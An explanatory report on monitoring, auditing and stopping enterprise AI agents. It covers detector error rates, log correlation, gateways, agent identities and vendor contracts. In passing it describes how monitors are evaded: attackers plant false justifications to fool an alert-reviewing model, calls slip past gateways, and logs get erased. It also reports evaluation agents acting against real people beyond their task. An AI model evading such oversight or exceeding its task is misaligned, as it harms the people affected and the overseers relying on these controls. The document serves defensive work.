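Both headline rates are less certain than they appear. In 14 of the 59 detections, the auditor refused to answer, which the framework counts as an alarm. Without those refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The false-alarm rate is based on 4 false alarms in 68 safe runs, so the true rate for similar work could plausibly be between 2% and 14%. On a separate validation set, it was 24.2%.

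The selection rules also missed things that full auditing caught. Two were browser clicks that the benchmark had recorded by element number, so the rules couldn't identify which button the agent had pressed.

| | AgentGuard | Rules by action type | Tether | Two-stage audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Tool call, agent's identity, session history | Type of each tool call | Each command's effects, labels on data | Pending action, task, recent steps |
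| Decision | Rules, a language model or a person | Flag risky types without approval | Refuse actions that break the policy | Rules select, a language model judges |
| Test set | None published | 1,931 attacks, 123 harmless runs | 344 attacks, 1,590 harmless runs | 81 unsafe runs, 68 safe runs |
| Detection | Unknown | 70.1% | 100% of runs it can model | 72.8% |
| False alarms | Unknown | 29.3% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
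| Cost or delay | Unknown | No figure (a similar tool took 0.198 ms per call) | No figure | 14,600 tokens per run, no figure for delay |

The methods can't be ranked from these columns, because each was tested against different attacks. Tether's test is the least relevant to a sales assistant, since it consisted of work with files and commands.

### Detectors that learn from past behaviour

Security teams already use behaviour analytics, which learns what is normal for each employee and flags departures from it. The closest published work on agents trains detectors on examples of hijacked and harmless sessions. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that no detector they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, even when the same design was almost perfect after training on the second. The detectors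 seem to have learned how each benchmark's authors generated their text.

A monitor without such training did much better. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may be optimistic.

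The evidence on ordinary behaviour analytics concerns people and conventional services. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large technology company. Learned baselines detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to ten a day, the baselines detected 7%.

Canale tested a narrower baseline, comparing how many rows each account read from a table with its usual number for that hour, and doing the same for copied data. This found 29 of 39 large data thefts without adding false alarms. Canale wrote the check after noticing that other methods missed these thefts, so it needs testing on new data, but a similar check might have caught the export in the Drift theft.

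A company's logging choices also limit which attacks it can detect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on agents' MCP sessions and scored them by how often they ranked an attack above a harmless session, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given little more than tool names and response lengths scored about 0.64, while those also given the arguments and responses scored above 0.89. A company that discards message contents to protect privacy therefore loses much of its ability to recognise attacks. Zavrak's detectors and those of Abbasi and colleagues classify a session only after it has ended, so they can help investigators but can't block the attack.

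Some failures never appear in tool calls. For example, a harness may shorten a long conversation and drop the account manager's instruction not to contact the customer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports a test with 120 planted faults of this and similar kinds. Only 16.7% were detectable from a log of tool calls, but records of what moved between the conversation, the agent's memory and its tools were enough to detect 91.7%, with no false alarms and a delay of microseconds per record. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the 91.7% detection rate is probably close to the best case.

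### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. In general:

```
share of alerts that are real = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

h = share of calls that are harmful      (0.0001)
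d = share of harmful calls detected      (0.99)
f = share of harmless calls flagged      (0.01)
```

When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 900 false alerts a day.

Published tests understate how many false alerts a detector would raise for each true one in practice, because they contain so many attacks. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had a respectable score of 0.879 on Zavrak's scale, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

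The methods in the table above would also raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the 100,000 calls belong to 10,000 tasks, ten of which are harmful. At the published false-positive rates, rules based on action type would flag about 2,900 harmless tasks a day, the two-stage audit about 590 and Tether about 470. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most of Tether's blocks would be false positives in ordinary use.

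Filtering calls before they reach the detector can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose simple rules pass only 5,000 of the 100,000 calls to the detector, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If the detector's error rates stay the same, false alerts fall to about 50 and 15% of alerts are real. But the selected calls look riskier than average, and detectors make more mistakes on such calls. The detector with the 0.879 score was about three times as likely to flag a harmless session designed to look suspicious as an ordinary one.

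The company could also filter the alerts afterwards. In Canale's simulation, a language model that reviewed alerts removed about 90% of the false ones from the analysts' queue, but it also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. The last row of the next table applies those rates to the example.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
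|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every call | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Rules select 5,000 calls first, same error rates | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Rules select 5,000 calls first, three times the false-alarm rate | 9 | 150 | 6% |
| Detector on every call, then a language model reviews alerts | 6 to 7 | 100 | 5 to 6% |

Attackers can exploit a model that closes alerts. In Canale's tests, an attacker who could retry wrote false explanations into fields such as the command line, claiming for example that an engineering team had authorised the work. Canale reduced the number of missed attacks by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and letting the model close only the rest. With this change, the model's verdicts caused no missed attacks in the first three simulated periods, but four in three new ones.

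### What companies say about their own detection

Vendors' surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies recognise problems late. According to Delinea, which sells access-management software, fewer than one in five respondents caught the latest out-of-scope access as it happened. A survey by the research firm EMA for the API-security company Cequence found that 32% detect and contain incidents within minutes. Trellix reported that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours. Splunk found that 38% had no clear owner for AI monitoring, so alerts could go unanswered.

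These answers can't be combined because Delinea's figure is about a single past event, EMA's is about a general ability, and Splunk's is about who is responsible. An insider incident may also involve only people and no AI agents.

None of the surveys can establish how often agents cause harm, because respondents can report only the incidents they found. If a company had 100 incidents and found 20 of them, after seven hours on average, it would report a detection time of seven hours, and the 80 it missed would not affect that figure. The share of companies reporting incidents also isn't a rate per agent or per call, because a company with ten thousand agents counts the same as one with three. The sponsors sell remedies, so they have a reason to choose questions and definitions that make the problem look large.

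### When blocking is worth its errors

A company has to decide whether to stop a flagged call or let it run and investigate later. Blocking is worthwhile if

```
p × L > (1 − p) × C
```

where `p` is the chance that the flagged call is harmful, `L` is the loss that blocking prevents and later detection would not, and `C` is the cost of stopping a harmless call.

If 1% of alerts are real, blocking is worthwhile only if `L` is more than 99 times `C`. For example, if a wrongly blocked call wastes ten minutes of the account manager's time, blocking has to save more than about 16 hours of work, or the equivalent in money, each time it stops a real attack. If 15% of alerts are real, the threshold falls to about an hour.

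This favours blocking actions that nobody can undo. If the agent wrongly changes a customer's phone number, someone can restore the old one from the log, so `L` is small. If it emails the contract to a stranger, detecting the mistake later recovers almost nothing. The company could therefore only log phone number changes, but block emails that send a contract to an address that neither the account manager nor the CRM supplied. It could also hold such an email and ask the account manager, as long as these questions are rare enough that she reads them.

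Delay depends mostly on whether a language model reviews the calls. At AgentWall's speed, checking all 100,000 calls against rules would take about 20 seconds a day. The models in Canale's simulation took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds per alert. At 6.1 seconds each, reviewing every call would add about 170 hours of waiting a day across all the agents, and reviewing 5,000 selected calls would add about 8 hours. A six-second delay before sending an email hardly matters, but a coding agent that makes 200 calls in a row would wait 20 minutes if each one were reviewed.

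### A trial that would settle it

The published tests replay recorded runs on benchmarks, so they can't be used to determine `p`, `L` and `C` for a particular company. A company could measure all three on its own agents.

The company would first run the candidate controls for several weeks without letting them block anything. Staff would check every flagged task and a random sample of the others. A control has to get through about 3,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm before the company can be reasonably confident that the control's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

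Meanwhile, a separate team would plant attacks, using dummy records and a test mailbox like those in the coverage test. The people who write the rules must not see these attacks in advance, because a trial with familiar attacks would greatly overstate the detection rate. Canale's complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but 17% of attacks of the types held back from tuning.

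The company would then randomly assign tasks to blocking or to logging with later review, and continue planting attacks at a low rate that the analysts don't know. In the blocking group, it would count the attacks stopped before anything reached the test mailbox, the harmless tasks interrupted and the time staff lost. In the logging group, it would measure how long analysts took to find each attack and how much of the damage they could still have reversed. It should keep separate results for emails, record changes, payments and commands, since the benefits of blocking may outweigh its errors for only some of them.

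## What a sufficient monitoring architecture contains

Before a company can run such a trial, it has to choose its controls, which requires knowing what it must be able to find out and stop. It can start from the recommendations in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote with five other agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). CISA (2026), one of the six, announced the document on 1 May. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts over 100 recommendations in it.

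None of them is binding. The agencies only recommend knowing what an agent can reach, though Larry Kovalsky of Netskope argues in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that it is now "a named federal security requirement".

### What the six agencies ask for

The agencies want operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning and decisions. They recommend several independent monitoring systems so that a company can check an agent's reports against system logs. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

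The agencies recommend an allow list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. Each agent should have its own identity with its own keys or certificates. A registry should list the agents and their roles, and systems should refuse any agent or key missing from it. The company should compare the registry with the agents actually running and log every change to an agent's identity or privileges. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

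A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies' examples are system resets, deletion of critical records, and network egress (traffic that leaves the company's network). Taken literally, the last example would require approval for every lookup in a cloud CRM, and the account manager would soon approve requests without reading them. A more workable interpretation is that a person should approve the destinations in advance.

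The guidance addresses different readers in different chapters. Its advice on monitoring and approval is for vendors and operators. Its advice on separate identities and the registry is for developers, and its advice on tool lists is for developers and vendors. A company that buys a finished agent can't build these into it, so it has to make them conditions of purchase.

The agencies admit that security tools for agents have gaps and that the standards are immature. The table compares their main recommendations with what products can do today.

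| Recommendation | What current products deliver |
|---|---|
| Monitor all operations | Detailed records for supported agents on the company's machines, and only what the provider exports for hosted ones |
| Allow only approved tools and versions | Gateways enforce a list of tools, but the company has to verify versions itself |
| Separate identity for each agent | Available on some platforms, in preview on others, often missing for agents built into SaaS applications |
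| Log changes of privilege | Sign-in services log them, but Copilot Studio's log has missed changes to agents' settings |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Gateways can hold a call, but not one to a hosted agent's built-in tools |
| Independent systems that check each other | The company has to combine products from several vendors |

The introduction to the guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out the renewal task, which involves customer records and contracts. The guidance's conclusion is milder, advising organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. A company that automates renewals from the start is taking a risk that the agencies advise against, however well it monitors the agent.

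### Agents, grants and identities

The first part of the architecture is an inventory of agents, because a company can't give an identity to an agent it doesn't know about. TechInformed reports that 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had found unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, a vendor, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

No single source lists every agent, so the company has to build an inventory from the OAuth grants in each important SaaS application, the agents listed by platforms such as Copilot Studio, the API keys it holds with AI providers, and an endpoint product's scan of company laptops. Each entry should include the agent's owner, where it runs, whose credentials it uses and what it can reach. The inventory goes out of date quickly. Kovalsky uses "authority drift" to describe how an agent's access grows as developers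 connect it to more tools and nobody reviews the total.

Next, each agent needs its own identity, as NIST's concept paper proposes. Agents that can send messages, change records or spend money should get theirs first.

### A gateway that agents cannot avoid

The company then puts its business tools behind an agent gateway. Agents must have no other route to those tools, so the network should refuse every connection the company hasn't approved, a policy called default deny.

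On the company's own server, the firewall can let the renewal agent connect only to the gateway and the model's provider. It should report any connections it blocks to the central log. A laptop is harder to restrict because its user needs the open web. The company can run the assistant in a sandbox with its own network rules, which must also apply to any program the assistant starts. Otherwise the altered price-check script could still send `C-4471.csv` to an outside server.

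The company has no firewall in front of an agent on an AI provider's servers, but it can set the CRM to accept agents' API requests only from the gateway's addresses. An API key that a developer left in a configuration file would then not work from any other address. Cloudflare recommended this kind of restriction after the Drift theft. The CRM has to support such restrictions, and they don't prevent a hosted agent from sending data out through the provider's own browsing tool.

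Testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed the value of limiting agents' network access. AISI gave agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing. Those agents were doing far riskier work than a sales assistant, but an office agent with open internet access can also act outside its task.

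### Local actions and hosted agents

A gateway doesn't monitor files and programs on the machine where the agent runs. Toyoda and colleagues found that no single monitoring placement covers every path. The company therefore needs the harness's log and a system sensor on any machine where agents can run commands. This matters most for coding agents and much less for an assistant that only calls the CRM and the mail service.

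For hosted agents, the company has to collect records from the provider that runs the agents and from the applications the agents use. It can also collect token counts, which measure how much text a model processes. Five allied cyber agencies suggested in October that companies send these counts to their central security log, because an unusual spike may mean that data is leaving the company (ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*). A spike can also have a harmless cause, such as someone giving the agent a long contract to read.

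### One record for each action

All these logs should go to one store, where the company can join them into a single record for each action. *Auditable Agents* gives a good test of whether a record is sufficient: it must show what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. For the lookup of C-4471, the joined record would be:

| Field | Entry | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `sales-assistant` | Token |
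| Delegating person | `account.manager` | Token |
| Task | Trace `7c1e`, "Prepare the renewal for C-4471" | Harness |
| Parent call | None, the account manager's request started it | Harness |
| Tool and server | `get_customer` on the CRM's MCP server | Gateway |
| Arguments | `customer_id`: C-4471 | Gateway |
| Data touched | Customer record C-4471 | CRM |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 1, policy version 12 | Gateway |
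| Result | Success, one record returned | CRM |
| Time | Sent 10:14:05, completed 10:14:06 | Gateway and CRM |

The parent call matters when one agent delegates to another. If the assistant asks a second agent to fetch the contract, the second agent's call to the document store has that request as its parent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing a hash of the parent's log entry as well, so that an investigator can find the exact entry in the first agent's log and detect any change to it. (A hash is a short code computed from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code.)

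*Agent Flight Recorder* also separates the action the model proposed from the command that actually ran. This is useful because a translation fault could make the two differ, as Guan's findings on agentgateway show. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) would add the policy version and a count of how often the agent's plan has changed since the user approved it.

Some arguments, such as the text of an email, are too sensitive to keep in a log that many people can read. The joined record can contain a hash of the text instead. If a stranger is later found to have the email, an investigator can hash that copy and confirm that the agent sent it. A plain hash doesn't protect short values such as customer numbers. Anyone could hash every number from C-0001 to C-9999 and look for a match, so the company has to use a hash that also depends on a secret key.

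Existing formats hold only part of this record. Microsoft documents a table for agent events in Sentinel, its central security-log product, with columns for the agent, user, session and tool. The table has no dedicated column for the policy decision, the parent call or the data touched, so Sentinel users would have to put these in a general field for additional information. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, shows a sample event for an agent's query to a customer database. The sample names the agent and the tool, but not the person the agent was working for. It also has a question mark in place of the customer's number, so an investigator could not tell whose record the agent had read.

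The agencies' list includes a model's reasoning. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so logged reasoning can only supplement a record of actions.

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes, and records in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Altering an old entry breaks this chain of hashes. Someone who controls the whole store could still rebuild the chain from that point, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

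### Following C-4471 through the logs

Joining the records requires an identifier that appears in more than one log. The July revision of MCP helps with this. Model Context Protocol now documents how a client can attach a trace identifier to each message, in the `_meta` field:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
    "00-7c1e9a5d20b84f3698e1d4c7aa52b06f-3d9f10b82c6e47a5-01"
}
```

The value has four parts. `00` is the format's version. The long number identifies the whole task, so the CRM lookup, the contract lookup and the email all carry it. The shorter number identifies the step that sent this message, and `01` means the sender is recording the trace. The shared task number restores the link between calls that MCP lost when it dropped sessions.

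Some software already followed this convention before Model Context Protocol documented it to keep other developers from inventing incompatible names. A harness may still omit the identifier, and a proxy that reads only the headers will miss it because `_meta` is in the message body.

With shortened identifiers, the logs for the lookup might be:

```
identity  10:14:03  token issued  agent=sales-assistant  user=account.manager
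harness   10:14:05  get_customer  C-4471  trace=7c1e
gateway   10:14:05  get_customer  C-4471  allow  trace=7c1e  request=g-502
laptop    10:14:05  connect       sales-assistant to gateway
CRM       10:14:06  read          C-4471  agent=sales-assistant  request=g-502
```

The trace number joins the harness's entry to the gateway's. The gateway gives the call a second number, `g-502`, and sends that number to the CRM so that the gateway's entry can be joined to the CRM's. The store can match the sign-in entry by agent, person and time, and the laptop's entry by program and time. Those two matches are less certain, especially if the assistant is working on several tasks at once.

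The gateway needs its own number because the harness supplies the trace number. A faulty or hijacked harness could omit the trace number or reuse one from another task, but it can't choose the number the gateway assigns. Many SaaS applications don't log a number that a caller sends them. The company then has to match the CRM's entry by agent, record and time, which is ambiguous when an agent reads the same record twice in a few seconds.

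### An event with no match

The joined store can also reveal calls that avoided the gateway. At 10:31, the CRM logs another lookup:

```
CRM       10:31:40  read          C-4502  agent=sales-assistant  request=(none)
```

The gateway has no entry for C-4502, but the CRM's log shows that the assistant read the record. Either the call reached the CRM by another route or the gateway failed to log it. The security team would first look for a direct OAuth grant or an old API key, then check whether the gateway lost any other entries at that time.

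A program can run this comparison. For each CRM event from an agent, it looks for a gateway entry with the same request number. It has to wait before raising an alert, because SaaS records can arrive an hour or more late. It also has to allow for one tool call producing several CRM events, such as a search followed by a read.

The comparison depends on the assistant and the account manager having separate identities. If the assistant used her token, the entry for C-4502 would contain only her name. Every record she opened in her own browser would also have no match at the gateway, so the one lookup that mattered would be lost among hundreds of ordinary ones.

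If the gateway allowed a call but the CRM has no entry for it, the call may have failed, or the CRM's log may have a gap like the one in Copilot's log. If the gateway logged one customer number but the CRM returned 4,000 records, the request probably changed before it reached the CRM, or the tool does more than its name suggests.

The company can compare harness and sensor logs in the same way to find local actions missing from the harness log. It can't do this for an action that only one system can record, such as a hosted agent opening a web page with the provider's own tool.

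*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. One engine would make each decision based on the whole task, including who delegated it and what the agent had already read. The network, identity, endpoint and data controls would then carry out that decision, and one record would link it to what each control did. This would avoid a weakness of separate products, which each evaluate an action from partial information. But every product would have to accept instructions from the same engine, and Tallam has tested only the engine's core, not a full system with live agents. A company can join its existing logs now, but this finds many problems only after they have happened.

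### Stopping an agent

Recognising a harmful agent is of little use if the company can't stop it. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a Delinea survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. Some organisations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the session.

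Stopping the sales assistant takes several steps. The gateway can refuse its calls immediately. The identity provider disables the assistant's identity, so it gets no new tokens. An administrator then revokes its refresh tokens and OAuth grants at the CRM, the document store and the mail service. This is necessary because an application may keep accepting a token until it expires, which took ten minutes in the earlier example. Finally, someone has to end the harness's process, any programs it started and any jobs it left in the scheduler.

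Standards could make this faster, but they are unfinished for agents. OpenID Foundation (2025) specifies a "session revoked" message that one service can send to another. The receiving service still has to act on it, and Olivier writes that the responsible working group is still extending these standards to agents. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft specification for a command that tells a provider to revoke all of one user's tokens. If the assistant works under the account manager's identity, that command would also disconnect every other application she uses.

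The company should therefore rehearse stopping an agent. A tester starts a long task on dummy records, halfway through gives the order to stop, and measures the time until the last action appears in any log. The test should include hosted agents, since closing the browser window may not end a session on the provider's servers.

NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency recommended similar preparations in October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists ways to stop an agent quickly, drills, and network allow lists routed through a monitored gateway. The agencies also advise confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but a stop procedure is just as useful for an AI sales assistant.

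### What the architecture costs

The joined records need little storage. If agents make 100,000 calls a day and each record takes 2 KB, the records add up to 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. Message contents take far more. Microsoft's network log can hold up to 65 KB for each request and each response. If every call reached that limit, 100,000 calls a day would produce 13 GB a day, or about 4.7 TB a year.

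Raw sensor data can also grow quickly. If every task produced as many raw events as AgentSight's attack test (521), 10,000 tasks a day would produce more than five million. The company could keep raw events for a few days and merged ones for longer. Most alerts will be false, so staff time for reviewing them is likely to cost more than storage.

The published delay figures are very small, but they cover only part of each call. Tallam measured single-digit microseconds per decision for the policy engine alone. A real call also has to travel to the gateway, which fetches a credential, forwards the request and scans the reply, so a company should measure the total delay with its own tools. For an agent whose model takes seconds to choose each step, even a tenth of a second per call would hardly matter.

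The effect on staff is more serious, because the joined store shows what the account manager asked for, when she asked and which customers she works with. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a valuable target, because it may contain whole tasks and the personal data an agent retrieved. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that live systems keep prompts and replies in a separate store with its own access rules and put only a reference in the log.

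That arrangement is a good compromise, because discarding the contents altogether would make attacks much harder to detect. The company can delete the contents after a few weeks and keep the short records for years. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views for different roles. An auditor would see policy versions and credential scopes, while a customer affected by an action would see only the action that involved them. The account manager's supervisor doesn't need to see her prompts. Rules on monitoring employees vary between countries, so the company should get legal advice before it turns on full logging.

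The gateway also becomes a single point of failure, because under default deny an outage stops every agent that depends on it. The company can run two copies in different locations, but it should avoid letting calls through unchecked when both fail, since an attacker could then cause an outage to get past the rules. People can still do the work during an outage because their browsers don't use the agent gateway. The account manager can open the CRM and write the renewal summary herself, provided staff still know how to do the task.

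### Where a small organisation should start

A small organisation doesn't need all of this at once. The typical Nudge Security customer with agents had only seven. An administrator can list that many in a spreadsheet in a day or two, remove grants that nobody uses and require approval for new ones. The organisation should turn on its applications' audit logs at the same time, because some providers record nothing until the customer enables the log.

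The organisation should then give a separate, limited account to each agent that can send messages, delete records or make payments, and practise disconnecting one of these agents. These steps mostly use settings in software that the organisation already pays for. They would let it find out what an agent did and disconnect that agent, but they wouldn't block a harmful action. Until the organisation has a control that can block one, it should keep its agents away from actions that nobody can undo, for example by letting the assistant draft emails that a person sends.

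A gateway is worth adding when several agents need to change records in the company's systems. A business that uses coding agents should put sensors on developers' machines earlier. The joined store can come last. Until then, someone can compare the CRM's log with the list of agents once a week and ask about any name that isn't on the list.

### What only providers can supply

A company can't log or stop what happens inside another company's service, so companies need to divide the monitoring between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and that the companies deploying agents configure and protect those logs. When a task passes through agents from several organisations, it recommends that whoever runs the layer coordinating them keep the records coherent.

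A contract with an AI provider or SaaS vendor should therefore cover:

- **Session records:** every tool call by a hosted agent, including calls to built-in tools, the web addresses it opened and the actions a control refused, with a maximum delay and a minimum retention period
- **Names in the log:** the agent and the person it acted for, along with any request number the customer's gateway sends
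- **Blocking:** a hook that holds chosen actions until the customer's own policy service has decided
- **Stopping:** a way to end a running session, with a time limit and a confirmation that it has ended
- **Notice:** a prompt warning when a log has missed events or when a change will switch off a customer's rules
- **Testing:** permission to plant harmless actions and compare them with the log, or an independent test where the customer can't observe the result

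The notice clause would have covered both the gap in Copilot's log and Microsoft's July change to Agent 365.

Vendors may offer a certificate instead of a test. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that nobody should accept the word "verified" by itself. The vendor should say who checked the records, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the system they checked.

A large bank may be able to negotiate all of this. A company with forty employees will probably have to accept standard terms, so it can only choose between products. Before it buys, it can ask each vendor for a sample log and check whether it shows the agent's name, the person's name and which record the agent read.
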